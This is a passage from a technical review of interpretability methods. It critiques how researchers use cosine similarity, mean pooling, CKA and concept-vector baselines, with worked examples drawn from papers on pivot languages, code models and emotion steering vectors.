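All of these corrections depend on there being a meaningful similarity to recover. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, an ICML workshop paper, Nielsen and Grivas (2026) show that the cosine between output vectors may have no connection with the model's predictions. They prove that for any two different output vectors, there is another model that gives exactly the same probabilities for every input but in which the two vectors have a cosine of 1, and another in which their cosine is -1.

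The proof uses the fact that adding the same vector v to every output vector leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the two output vectors a and b, choosing v = -(a + b)/2 turns them into (a - b)/2 and (b - a)/2, which point in opposite directions. Choosing v = -a + (b - a)/2 instead turns them into (b - a)/2 and 3(b - a)/2, which point in the same direction.

*Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) gives an example in which a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting (0.75, 0.75) from every output vector gives (0.25, -0.25) and (-0.25, 0.25), with a cosine of -1. Subtracting (1.25, 0.25) instead gives (-0.25, 0.25) and (-0.75, 0.75), with a cosine of 1.

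Centring settles which v to use, because all these versions have the same centred vectors. But it still doesn't connect the cosine to the predictions. Another of Nielsen's examples has five centred output vectors, including (-0.9, 0.3), (-1, 0) and (-0.9, -0.3). The first and third of these have a cosine of 0.8, but their labels can never tie for the highest probability, because whenever their scores are equal, another label has a higher score. Two labels whose vectors have a cosine of about -0.6 can tie for the highest probability.

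According to Nielsen and Grivas, the cosines between *differences* of output vectors determine which rankings of the labels a model can produce. Adding v to every vector doesn't change these differences.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to hidden states. Adding v to every final state changes each token's score by the dot product of v with that token's output vector. This amount differs between tokens, so the predictions change, as Nielsen notes.

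Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that any invertible linear map applied to a representation can be undone in the weights that multiply it. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every final state by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every output vector by 10 leaves their dot products, and therefore the predictions, unchanged.

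Take four final states, a = (1, 2), b = (1, -2), c = (-1, 2) and d = (-1, -2). Their cosines before and after this change are:

| Pair | Original | First coordinate multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | -0.60 | 0.92 |
| a and c | 0.60 | -0.92 |
| a and d | -1 | -1 |
| Average of all six pairs | -0.33 | -0.33 |

The state most similar to a is c in one version and b in the other. A baseline doesn't resolve the conflict, because it is -0.33 in both. Centring doesn't either, because the mean vector is already zero.

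Whitening does resolve this, because the whitened cosines stay the same under any invertible linear change. In this example, a has a cosine of zero with both b and c in either version. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state that for a broad family of models, identical predictions imply representations that agree up to an invertible linear map. Within that family, models with the same predictions would therefore have the same whitened cosines if these are computed from the same texts. Whitening still amplifies noise and requires a large sample, as described above.

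Inner layers have less of this freedom. In most language models, each part of a layer first normalises the running total, which includes dividing it by a measure of its size. Rotating all the states or scaling them all equally is compatible with this step, but neither changes a cosine. After normalisation, the weights that follow can't in general undo the effect of an arbitrary stretch. In GPT-2, the normalisation also subtracts the average of a state's coordinates, so adding the same large number to every coordinate of every hidden state wouldn't affect any prediction. It would push all raw cosines towards 1, and centring would remove this effect completely.

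How a model is trained also influences which of the equivalent versions it ends up with. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) derived this for simple linear models, where the cosines are either not unique or depend on the regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training.

The cosine between two hidden states depends on the coordinates that a particular network learned in training. A baseline shows whether the cosine is unusual in those coordinates. To find out whether the model uses the similarity, researchers have to change the states and observe the effect on the output.

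## Averaged texts and the claim that models think in English or Python

A sentence and its translation usually have different numbers of tokens, so they can't be compared state by state. Many researchers instead average the states of each text into one vector (mean pooling) and take the cosine of the two averages. Averaging raises the baseline cosine, and more so for long texts than for short ones.

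Several groups have argued that language models process French or Chinese text in an internal form close to English, which would make English a *pivot language*. Others have looked for a pivot among programming languages. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, argue that text length may explain much of the evidence for pivot languages. Cosines between averaged states do depend on text length, but the paper's formula doesn't support its conclusions about Python and English.

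### How averaging raises the baseline

If each state is the mean vector μ plus a deviation, averaging n states leaves μ as it is. When the deviations are independent, their average has a variance of only v/n. Let ρ = v/‖μ‖², so that the baseline for single tokens is 1/(1 + ρ). For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, Mitra and Kumar derive

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

The result rises with both lengths, whatever the texts are about.

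They illustrate this with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, where μ has length 10 and every coordinate of the noise has variance 1. Then v is 4,096, ‖μ‖² is 100 and ρ is about 41. Two single vectors have an expected cosine of 0.02, so they look unrelated. The averages of two sets of 100 vectors have an expected cosine of 0.71, although they share only μ.

The tokens of a real text are not independent, because they share a subject, a language and a style. If a fraction τ of the variance is common to all tokens of a text, the variance of the average is v(τ + (1 - τ)/n), which never falls below τv. With τ = 0.1, the expected cosine in the example would be 0.18 instead of 0.71, and it would approach only 0.20 as the texts grew longer.

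Measurements on CodeLlama, a code model built on Llama 2, suggest that this matters. A single-token baseline of 0.2, as in the Llama model mentioned earlier, corresponds to ρ = 4, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.96 for unrelated texts of 100 tokens. But Diera and colleagues found average cosines as low as 0.74 between unrelated programs in one layer of CodeLlama. Their programs came from 11 programming languages, which may have different mean vectors, and that would also lower the average.

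### When length matters most

Mitra and Kumar write that the effect of length grows in proportion to anisotropy, which they identify with ρ. This is backwards, because a strongly anisotropic model has a long mean vector relative to the noise, and therefore a small ρ. The table shows the formula's values for unrelated texts of equal length.

| ρ | Single tokens | 100 tokens each | 200 tokens each | Effect of doubling |
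|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For two texts of equal length n, the baseline is b_n = n/(n + ρ), and its rate of change with the logarithm of n is b_n(1 - b_n). This rate is largest when n = ρ, where b_n is 0.5. If ρ is much smaller than n, the averages are already almost parallel to μ, and extra tokens barely change the baseline. If ρ is much larger than n, noise still dominates the averages.

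The derivation assumes that ‖μ‖ is much larger than the typical length of the noise, so ρ is far below 1 and the effect would be tiny. The test with random vectors shows a large effect because it breaks this assumption, with a μ of length 10 and noise of typical length 64.

The same confusion affects their test on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They compared 400 captions of varying length with one fixed image of random noise. When they averaged each caption's token states, length explained less than 1% of the variance in the cosine. They attribute this to CLIP's low anisotropy, which they say makes ρ small, but low anisotropy makes ρ large. The comparison is also a poor test of the formula because only one of the two vectors is an average of tokens. If the image vector is nearly perpendicular to the captions' mean vector, caption length will have little effect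 on the expected cosine at any ρ.

### Python and the length of programs

The main experiment uses HumanEvalPack, a set of 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each problem, Mitra and Kumar measured how close the other languages are to Python by taking each language's cosine with Python and subtracting its average cosine with all the other languages. They averaged this over the middle half of the layers. They then tried to predict the result from three properties of the solutions: the ratio of the shortest to the longest in tokens, the differences in syntax tree depth, and the fraction of tokens they share.

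| Model | Variance explained by length ratio | 95% interval | Variance explained by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 72% | 62–80% | 72% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 75% | 66–81% | 75% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 67% | 54–76% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52% | 36–67% | 53% |

In every model, the other languages look closer to Python when the solutions have similar lengths. The pattern also appears in natural language. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23% of the variance in the cosine between 442 English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for 428 English-German pairs.

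These correlations are strong, but explained variance does not measure the size of an effect. If all the cosines lie between 0.97 and 0.98, length can explain most of the differences between them without changing any of them by more than 0.01.

Mitra and Kumar conclude that Python looks central because its programs have fewer tokens, but their formula implies the opposite. A short text keeps more noise in its average, which lowers its expected cosine with every other text. If ρ is 10, the Python solution has 100 tokens, and the Java and Go solutions have 200 each, the expected cosine is 0.930 between Python and Java but 0.952 between Java and Go. If the Python solution has 180 tokens instead, its expected cosine with Java rises to 0.950, still just below the cosine between Java and Go.

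This example reproduces the reported positive correlation, since Python moves closer as the lengths become more equal. But Python never gets closer than the other languages. Content shared by both solutions doesn't reverse the effect, because it acts like an addition to μ. If length works as the formula describes, it would make a special role for Python harder to detect rather than create the appearance of one. The same is true of English when the English text has fewer tokens than its translations.

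The formula depends on the number of tokens in each text, not on the ratio of their lengths. In the test with random vectors, one text always has 100 tokens and the other has between 100 and about 333. The most unequal pairs have the highest expected cosine, 0.79 compared with 0.71 for equal lengths, because they contain the most tokens. In the code experiment, by contrast, solutions closer in length score higher.

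A difference in length may also reflect a real difference in content. A Java or Go program that is much longer than its Python counterpart often contains type declarations and other code that the Python version lacks, and a translation of very different length may be a loose one. A suitable baseline would pair each Python solution with a Java solution to a *different* problem, matched for token count. If similarity depends on length in the same way for these unrelated pairs, the correlation is an artefact, and if it doesn't, the correlation reflects differences in content that accompany differences in length.

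### The change of sign under CKA

To remove the effect of length, Mitra and Kumar replaced the cosine with CKA, which scores the similarity of two sets of states from 0 to 1. In CodeLlama-7B, the three properties together then explained 13% of the variance instead of 72%. The standardised coefficient for the length ratio (the predicted change, in standard deviations, when the ratio rises by one standard deviation) went from +0.86 to -0.37. Mitra and Kumar infer that Python is less similar to the other languages than those languages are to each other.

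The coefficient can't support that inference because it describes how closeness to Python varies *between problems* with different length ratios. Whether Python is closer than Java or Go on average depends on the average scores, and the coefficient could be positive or negative in either case.

There are also problems with the measure itself. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Their version takes two matrices X and Y with one row per example and one column per coordinate:

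CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula requires the states to be centred first, but Mitra and Kumar print it without this requirement. They say in one place that CKA ignores a shift along μ because such a shift is an invertible linear map, and in another that CKA is not invariant to shifts.

CKA ignores a shift, which is not a linear map, because it centres the states. Rotating all the states or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA either, but stretching a single coordinate does, so CKA isn't invariant to all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They prove that a measure invariant to all such maps can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as examples, which is usual when comparing a few dozen tokens in 4,096 dimensions.

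Mitra and Kumar also report a third measure, the RV coefficient, for which the coefficient of the length ratio is +0.51. According to Kornblith and colleagues, the RV coefficient and linear CKA are the same quantity, so correct calculations on the same states should agree. But the length ratio's coefficients for the two measures have opposite signs. The states or the processing must have differed, so the change of sign is not good evidence about Python.

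The cosine and CKA also compare different parts of the texts. CKA needs matching rows, so Mitra and Kumar computed it only on tokens that occur in both texts, and they required at least three such tokens for each sentence pair. In a French and an English sentence, the shared tokens are often names, numbers and punctuation. This selection leaves out most of the words that a translation changes and, in programs, much of the code that only one language needs.

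On these shared tokens, CKA averaged 0.9997 for both English-French and English-German in Mistral-7B. Mitra and Kumar interpret this as nearly complete convergence between the languages. But the states of matching tokens are similar even in unrelated texts, and CKA can be close to 1 by chance when there are few tokens and many dimensions. If the shared tokens include a first token with a huge state, it could also dominate the score. A CKA of 0.9997 therefore needs a baseline, as a cosine of 0.95 does. One could pair each English sentence with the French translation of a different sentence, keeping the number of shared tokens the same, and see whether CKA falls.

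### Code models after centring and length matching

After measuring their baselines, Diera and colleagues tested the claims about Python on 7,735 solutions to competitive programming problems, written in 11 languages. They kept the shortest accepted solution for each problem and language. Average lengths ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust.

Length was clearly related to the raw cosines. Language pairs that differed more in length had less similar average vectors, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.49 in absolute value. The correlation between a programming language's average program length and its similarity to English problem descriptions reached 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. These two correlations rest on only 11 languages, but they are large enough to make the uncorrected ranking useless.

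To correct for this, they centred the vectors and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the ratio of the longest to the shortest average length across languages from 6.1 to 1.6. Centring removes μ, so unrelated texts have an expected cosine of about zero at any length. Related texts still look more alike when they are longer, because averaging more tokens removes more of the noise around their shared content. Matching the lengths reduces this effect.

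After these corrections, they found groups of similar languages but no universal centre. Python and Ruby were close in all three models, while C and C++ were close in two. However, the absence of a centre follows partly from the method. After centring, the average vectors m_1, m_2, … of the languages, weighted by their numbers of programs n_1, n_2, …, add up to zero. For any language a, therefore,

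Σ n_b (m_a · m_b) = -n_a ‖m_a‖², summed over all other languages b

The right-hand side is negative unless m_a is zero, so no language can have a positive cosine with all the others. A language exactly in the middle would have an average vector of zero, which has no direction. Distances between the averages would be a better way to look for a centre.

The result for English is more convincing. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to the problem descriptions in all three models, and Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest away. The remaining differences in length don't explain this order. C++ and Python have the shortest programs in the matched set, averaging 371 and 384 characters, but they are at opposite ends of the ranking. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain it either, since Java shares the most words with the descriptions.

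Diera and colleagues also tested whether one language's vectors can serve as a pivot between two others. They learned rotations that map the two languages into the pivot's space, then searched 100 candidates for the solution to the same problem. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct solution. A random order would score 0.052 on average.

| Pivot | Between programming languages | From English to code |
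|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 0.217 | 0.141 |
| Python | 0.197 | 0.124 |
| JavaScript | 0.221 | 0.109 |
| C++ | 0.204 | 0.107 |
| PHP | 0.208 | 0.102 |
| Rust | 0.187 | 0.084 |

For searches between programming languages, the pivots perform about equally well, and Python comes tenth of 11 when they are ranked within each task. For searches from English, Ruby and Python are the two best pivots at every number of dimensions the researchers tried. They conclude that Python has a special relation to English rather than a central place among programming languages. Because the researchers impose the rotations from outside the model, the test can't show that a model itself passes through Python.

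### Unrelated questions as a reference curve

*LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models choose their output language, treats high averaged cosines between translations as evidence of a shared meaning space. It reports cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 between English prompts and their translations in the middle layers of BLOOM-7.1B, and describes averaging as robust to differences in tokenisation. But Holmström and colleagues found that the baseline for single states in BLOOM-7.1B already reaches 0.95, and averaging whole prompts should raise it further.

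The change in similarity across layers is also ambiguous. Tamo and colleagues found that similarity rises in the early layers, levels off and then falls in the late layers, which they interpret as stages of alignment, reasoning and language-specific output. But the baseline cosine of unrelated states follows the same pattern in most of the model families that Holmström and colleagues examined.

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) include the missing baseline in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They taught models facts about 200 invented authors, then trained them to stop answering questions about two of these authors. To see what had changed inside the models, they compared the states of English questions and their translations at each layer, and in one plot they added the similarity between unrelated questions. This was also high, so the researchers interpret only differences between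 layers and between versions of the model, not the absolute values.

They used the last token's state instead of an average, so the formula for averaged texts doesn't apply. However, they computed the reference curve only for the original model. Further training can move the baseline, so the version trained to know the facts and the version then trained to withhold them each need their own curve.

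Their best evidence for shared representations comes from the models' answers. One version of Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in Turkish and scored 99% on Turkish questions but only 11% on English ones. Training it to withhold the facts in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 percentage points. The English questions must have activated something that the Turkish answers depend on, even though the model could rarely answer them.

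### Evidence for an English pivot besides cosine

Mitra and Kumar write that the best-known papers on English as a pivot rely mainly on averaged cosines, but the two they discuss at greatest length do not.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the *logit lens* to Llama-2 models. This method converts a state from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Each prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur". In the largest model, the middle layers favoured the English word "flower", and the correct Chinese word overtook it only in about the last ten of 80 layers. Every measurement used the state of a single token, so there was no average for text length to affect.

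They did use cosines for one question, with a baseline. They measured how closely a state aligns with the model's output vectors and divided this by how closely the output vectors align with each other. The ratio was about 20% until the Chinese word took over, then rose to 30%. Because most of the state had little to do with the next word, they concluded that the model works with concepts biased towards English rather than literally translating into English.

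The logit lens also has a baseline problem, because the mean vector contributes about the same amount to a token's score for every prompt. If the mean vector favours English words in general, "flower" could score higher than the Chinese word even when the rest of the state favours neither. This preference could not explain why the English word has the right meaning. Subtracting the mean vector before applying the lens would separate a general preference for English from one that depends on the word.

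Tokenisation also affects the lens in another way. When the task was only to repeat a word, the English phase was weaker for Chinese, where every test word was a single token, than for most other languages, where many words were split into several tokens.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the lens to freely generated sentences in four models. In Mandarin sentences, the English equivalent of the generated word appeared in the inner layers for 41% to 71% of words. The share was lowest in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages, and highest in Gemma-2-27B. This happened far more often for nouns and verbs than for function words.

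They also intervened in the models. For each of 72 target words, they computed a steering vector from example sentences and added it to the states while the model wrote in another language. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They took cosines between steering vectors from different languages, but a steering vector is a difference between states, so the mean vector largely cancels.

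The objection about length doesn't undermine this result, which is stronger evidence than any similarity score because it concerns what the model writes. But it doesn't settle whether the model thinks in English. Schut and colleagues interpret it that way, while Wendler and colleagues favor the view that the model uses a shared concept space that lies closer to English. The steering results would also fit a shared space in which English examples give cleaner directions because the model was trained on more English.

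The case for a Python pivot is much weaker, and the code studies that Mitra and Kumar seem to have in mind don't support it. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used the logit lens on two Llama-based models translating between programming languages and found that English words were the most common in the inner layers. They also averaged states, but counted two equivalent programs as aligned only if their cosine was higher than the cosine between either program and any non-equivalent one, which gives the comparison a baseline. C# was the best-aligned language overall, and Python was among the less aligned. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, describe middle layers that represent the meaning of code largely independently of the programming language.

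An experiment like that of Schut and colleagues could test directly whether Python is a pivot. One would compute steering vectors for the same programming concept from Python and from Java, then add each while the model writes Java. If Python is a pivot, the Python vectors should steer the model better than the Java vectors, even though the output is Java.

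## Baselines for concept vectors

A concept vector is the difference between two average states, such as the average for happy texts minus the average for neutral ones. Both averages contain the layer's mean vector, so it cancels, and the high baseline cosine of raw states no longer applies. But the baseline can still be above zero. If two concept vectors subtract the same average, they share whatever error that average contains, which raises their cosine even if the concepts are unrelated.

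*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes bipolar differences, which contrast two opposite values of an attribute, from unipolar ones, which contrast its presence with its absence:

δ_bi = μ_+ - μ_-

δ_uni = μ_+ - μ_0

Here μ_+ and μ_- are the average states for texts with opposite values, such as positive and negative sentiment, and μ_0 is the average for texts that represent the concept's absence. Researchers who compare many unipolar vectors often subtract the same μ_0 to compute each one, which affects the baseline.

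### Subtracting one neutral average from every concept

Suppose the concepts are meaningless, and the texts for each are random draws from the same population as the neutral texts. Every average is then the mean vector plus a sampling error. If e_1 and e_2 are the errors of two concept averages and e_0 is the error of the neutral average, the two concept vectors are e_1 - e_0 and e_2 - e_0. Their dot product is

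e_1 · e_2 - e_1 · e_0 - e_2 · e_0 + ‖e_0‖²

For independent errors, the first three terms average zero, which leaves ‖e_0‖². The average of n states with total variance v has an error whose squared length averages v/n. With n texts per concept and m neutral texts, therefore,

expected cosine ≈ (v/m) / (v/n + v/m) = n / (n + m)

| Texts per concept | Neutral texts | Expected cosine of meaningless concepts |
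|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

These values are calculated rather than measured, and they assume independent texts and errors spread over many directions. The expected cosine is 0.5 whenever all the averages are equally noisy, however many texts they contain, because more texts shrink the shared and separate errors by the same factor. The expected cosine is -0.5 if the shared average is subtracted in one vector and added in the other, as in a - b and b - c.

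Vectors for real concepts have a shared component, with squared length S, and a component specific to each concept, with squared length P. The expected cosine between two of these vectors is S/(S + P). The shared component includes the error in the neutral average and any systematic difference between the neutral texts and all the concept texts, such as format. The specific component includes the concept's sampling error and its content.

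A large neutral sample nearly removes shared error. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computed 500 concept vectors in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, each by subtracting the average state for 100 baseline words from the state for a single prompt. Their average pairwise cosine was 0.032, close to the 0.01 in the table. With few neutral texts, one can split them in half and subtract the average of a different half from each of the two concepts being compared.

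### Subtracting the average of all concepts

Many studies subtract the average over all k concepts instead, which amounts to centring a small group on its own mean. The resulting vectors d_1 to d_k add up to zero, so

0 = ‖d_1 + … + d_k‖² = Σ ‖d_i‖² + Σ d_i · d_j, with the second sum over all i ≠ j

If the vectors all have length L and their average pairwise cosine is c, this becomes kL² + k(k - 1)L²c = 0, which gives the value mentioned earlier for centred states:

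c = -1 / (k - 1)

When concepts are unrelated and their averages are equally noisy, every pair has the same expected cosine, which is -0.05 for 20 concepts and -0.5 for three. When concepts are related, this value is still the average over all pairs, so some pairs can be very similar only if others have cosines below it.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues used this method for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion. The researchers averaged the states within each story from the 50th token on, then across the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed the directions that account for half of the variance in emotionally neutral transcripts. With k = 171, the expected cosine is -0.006, so zero is a good reference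 for the average pair.

Cosines between individual pairs of vectors vary far more than they would for random directions. The top two principal components of the 171 vectors account for 26% and 15% of their variance. If the vectors have equal length, then their pairwise cosines must have a root mean square of at least 0.29. A cosine of 0.3 between two emotions is therefore ordinary, although it would be about 20 standard deviations from zero for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

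### Emotion vectors in small models

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, looked for 20 of these emotions in models with at most 8 billion parameters. In the main method, the model wrote ten stories per emotion. Jeong averaged the middle-layer states from the midpoints of the stories, subtracted an average for neutral text and scaled the result to length 1. Jeong took a low average cosine between the 20 vectors as a sign of good separation.

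To allow for anisotropy, Jeong also measured the average cosine between 20 emotionally neutral factual sentences. The last column below gives the calculated gap that 20 meaningless concepts would show if their vectors had an average cosine of 0.5.

| Model | Neutral sentences | Emotion vectors | Reported gap | Gap for meaningless concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.808 | 0.357 | 0.451 | 0.308 |
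| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.686 | 0.441 | 0.245 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.988 | – | – | 0.488 |

Jeong interprets the two reported gaps as confirmation of emotion-specific structure, but the baseline appears to come from raw states, while the emotion vectors are differences. The paper presents the baseline as a correction for the anisotropy of hidden states and mentions no subtraction. The baseline's value, 0.988, is also typical of raw states with a long mean vector. If Jeong had subtracted an average of three neutral passages from each sentence, the formula would predict a cosine of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, unless the sentences differed systematically from the passages.

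The gaps are therefore differences between unlike quantities. Most of each gap would appear even if the emotion labels were meaningless, and Gemma 3's would be the largest just because its raw baseline is the highest.

The emotion vectors may still contain emotion-specific content. Their average cosines are 0.357 and 0.441, and sampling error alone would not produce values below 0.5 if the neutral average came from ten stories or fewer. Jeong doesn't report how many neutral stories there were. One could test this directly by shuffling the emotion labels among the stories, recomputing the 20 vectors with the same neutral average, and repeating this many times. If the emotions have distinct representations, the real vectors should have a *lower* average cosine than the shuffled ones.

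A second method gave models three prepared passages per emotion and three neutral passages for comparison. The average cosine was between 0.596 and 0.668 in all eight models tested. With three passages on each side, sampling error alone gives 0.5 in any model. Because every model read the same passages, a systematic difference between the emotional and neutral ones could account for the rest. The stability across models therefore need not reflect a relatively fixed property of how models understand text, as Jeong suggests it does.

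The story method gave lower cosines in all seven models where Jeong compared the two methods. The methods differ in the number of texts, their content and the token at which Jeong read the state, so each needs its own shuffled baseline. The reported significance test doesn't replace these baselines. It compares ten averages that each leave out one story with three averages that each leave out one passage. Averages of this kind share most of their data, and the p-value of 0.007 is the smallest the test can give for groups of ten and three.

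Jeong also measured the separation at four depths in SmolLM2. The average cosine was 0.960 at layer 6, 0.357 at layer 12, 0.407 at layer 18 and 0.930 at layer 24, which Jeong takes as a sign that emotion representations concentrate in the middle layers. A cosine of 0.960 means that the shared part S is 24 times the specific part P, so the layer-6 vectors consist almost entirely of the general difference between neutral text and emotional stories. One would have to remove the shared part to find out whether emotion-specific content is weak at that layer or only small compared with that difference.

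### Headroom and steering effects

Jeong also added each emotion vector to the models' states and measured how far the states moved along it. For "happy", the states moved 23 units in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2 and 4,363 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Jeong attributes most of this difference to anisotropy and tried to correct for it by dividing the movement by the headroom, which is 0.314 in Llama-3.2 and 0.012 in Gemma 3. This instead increased the ratio between the models from about 190 to about 5,000.

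Headroom is the wrong divisor because it applies to cosines between raw states, which can't exceed 1. Movement along a vector is a length and has no such limit. Jeong scaled each added vector to a fixed fraction β of the state's length. If u is the emotion vector at length 1, adding β‖h‖u to a state h moves it along u by

(h + β‖h‖u) · u - h · u = β‖h‖

At the layer where one adds the vector, the movement depends only on the chosen strength and the length of the state, not on the mean vector's direction. Jeong added vectors at every layer, so the total is more complicated, but the large values for Gemma 3 probably reflect mainly its long states. Dividing by the length of the states would be a more suitable correction.

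### Whether opposite emotions have opposite vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues found negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness. Jeong found no negative cosines in any small model, even between opposite emotions. The lowest values were 0.182 for loving and hostile in Mistral 7B and 0.322 for happy and sad in SmolLM2. Jeong suggests that small models may lack the capacity to organise emotions by whether they are pleasant, but cautions that anisotropy may be partly responsible.

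The choice of reference may explain the contrast. Jeong describes the Anthropic method as subtracting a neutral baseline, but Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average emotion. We can estimate what the same step would do to Jeong's vectors. Let c be the average cosine of k vectors of length 1, and suppose that all of them are equally close to their mean. The squared length of that mean is

M = (1 + (k - 1)c) / k

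and subtracting the mean from every vector changes a cosine s to (s - M)/(1 - M).

For SmolLM2, M is 0.389, and correcting for it changes the cosine between happy and sad from 0.322 to -0.11. For Mistral 7B, M is 0.467, and the cosine between loving and hostile changes from 0.182 to -0.53. An average pair would have a corrected cosine of -0.05, so the Mistral result would be clear evidence of opposition and the SmolLM2 result would be weak evidence. The small models' positive cosines before correction therefore don't show that they lack an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions.

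### Shared speakers and the same-concept ceiling

Concept vectors can have more in common than the neutral average subtracted from each of them. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Each vector was the average state for 800 recordings of an emotion minus the average for neutral recordings. The same ten speakers recorded all the emotions, so any peculiarity of their voices could affect every vector.

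Kuli therefore computed each vector from five of the speakers and compared it with vectors from the other five. Angry had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Happy had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Kuli estimates that about a third of the similarity between different emotions in the full data came from shared speakers. Some of that third may instead reflect noise, because vectors from five speakers are noisier than vectors from ten, which lowers their cosines whether or not speakers are shared.

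The cosine between two estimates of the same emotion provides an upper reference to go with the lower one. A cosine of 0.60 is high, even though the scale ends at 1, because this upper reference is only 0.65. Sad was more distinct, and the cosine between its two estimates was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

These margins matched the steering results. When Kuli added the angry vector, a separate emotion classifier gave the speech an average probability of 0.18 for angry and 0.33 for happy. With the surprise vector, the averages were 0.14 for surprise and 0.46 for happy. Only the sad vector produced speech that expressed the intended emotion at least as strongly as real recordings did.

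Removing the direction that the emotions share changed the cosine between angry and happy from 0.69 to -0.56. If that direction is roughly the average of the three vectors for angry, happy and surprise, the expected cosine after removing it is -0.5 even for unrelated emotions, so the negative value doesn't show that angry and happy are opposites.

### Text vectors and image vectors

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a shared reference. They studied three models, each of which uses the same weights to produce text and images, and asked whether a vector computed from text can steer images, and vice versa.

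Each of eight concepts has 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images that differ only in the concept, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", or two edits of the same picture. The concept's text vector is the average difference within the sentence pairs, and its image vector is the average difference within the image pairs. Because the two vectors have no average in common, the text vector of one concept and the image vector of an unrelated concept should have an expected cosine of about zero.

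Zeng and colleagues correctly used a baseline near zero to judge the cosine of 0.47 between the text and image vectors for emotion. The baseline for raw states doesn't apply, because each vector is a difference within one modality. In the middle layers of UniAR, the 8-billion-parameter model on which transfer worked best, random states had an average cosine of about 0.75 within text or within images and 0.65 between the two, so 0.47 would look low against the raw baseline.

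| Concept | Cosine between text and image vectors in UniAR | Standard deviations above zero for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Color (blue or red) | 0.60 | 39 |
| Emotion (sad or happy) | 0.47 | 30 |
| Age (young or old) | 0.31 | 20 |
| Cleanness (clean or dirty) | 0.20 | 13 |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 0.14 | 9 |
| Depth (far or near) | 0.03 | 2 |
| Size (small or large) | -0.02 | -1 |
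| Position (left or right) | -0.02 | -2 |

Cosines between random directions in d dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 here, so Zeng and colleagues treat anything above 0.03 as more than chance. This is the paper's only baseline for these cosines. It is lenient because real concept vectors are spread unevenly across the available dimensions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the cosines between the 500 concept vectors had a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times the value for random directions in that model. If UniAR's vectors scattered as widely, a cosine of 0.47 would be less than two standard deviations from zero.

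The spread in UniAR is probably much smaller, since three of the eight concepts have cosines within 0.03 of zero. Those vectors also come from averages over 100 pairs instead of single prompts. But even a spread twice as wide as 1/√d, which Patrawala and colleagues found for layer contributions, would matter in the other two models. In Liquid, the cosine for cleanness is 0.08, which is five standard deviations above zero by the random-direction baseline but would be only about two with the wider spread.

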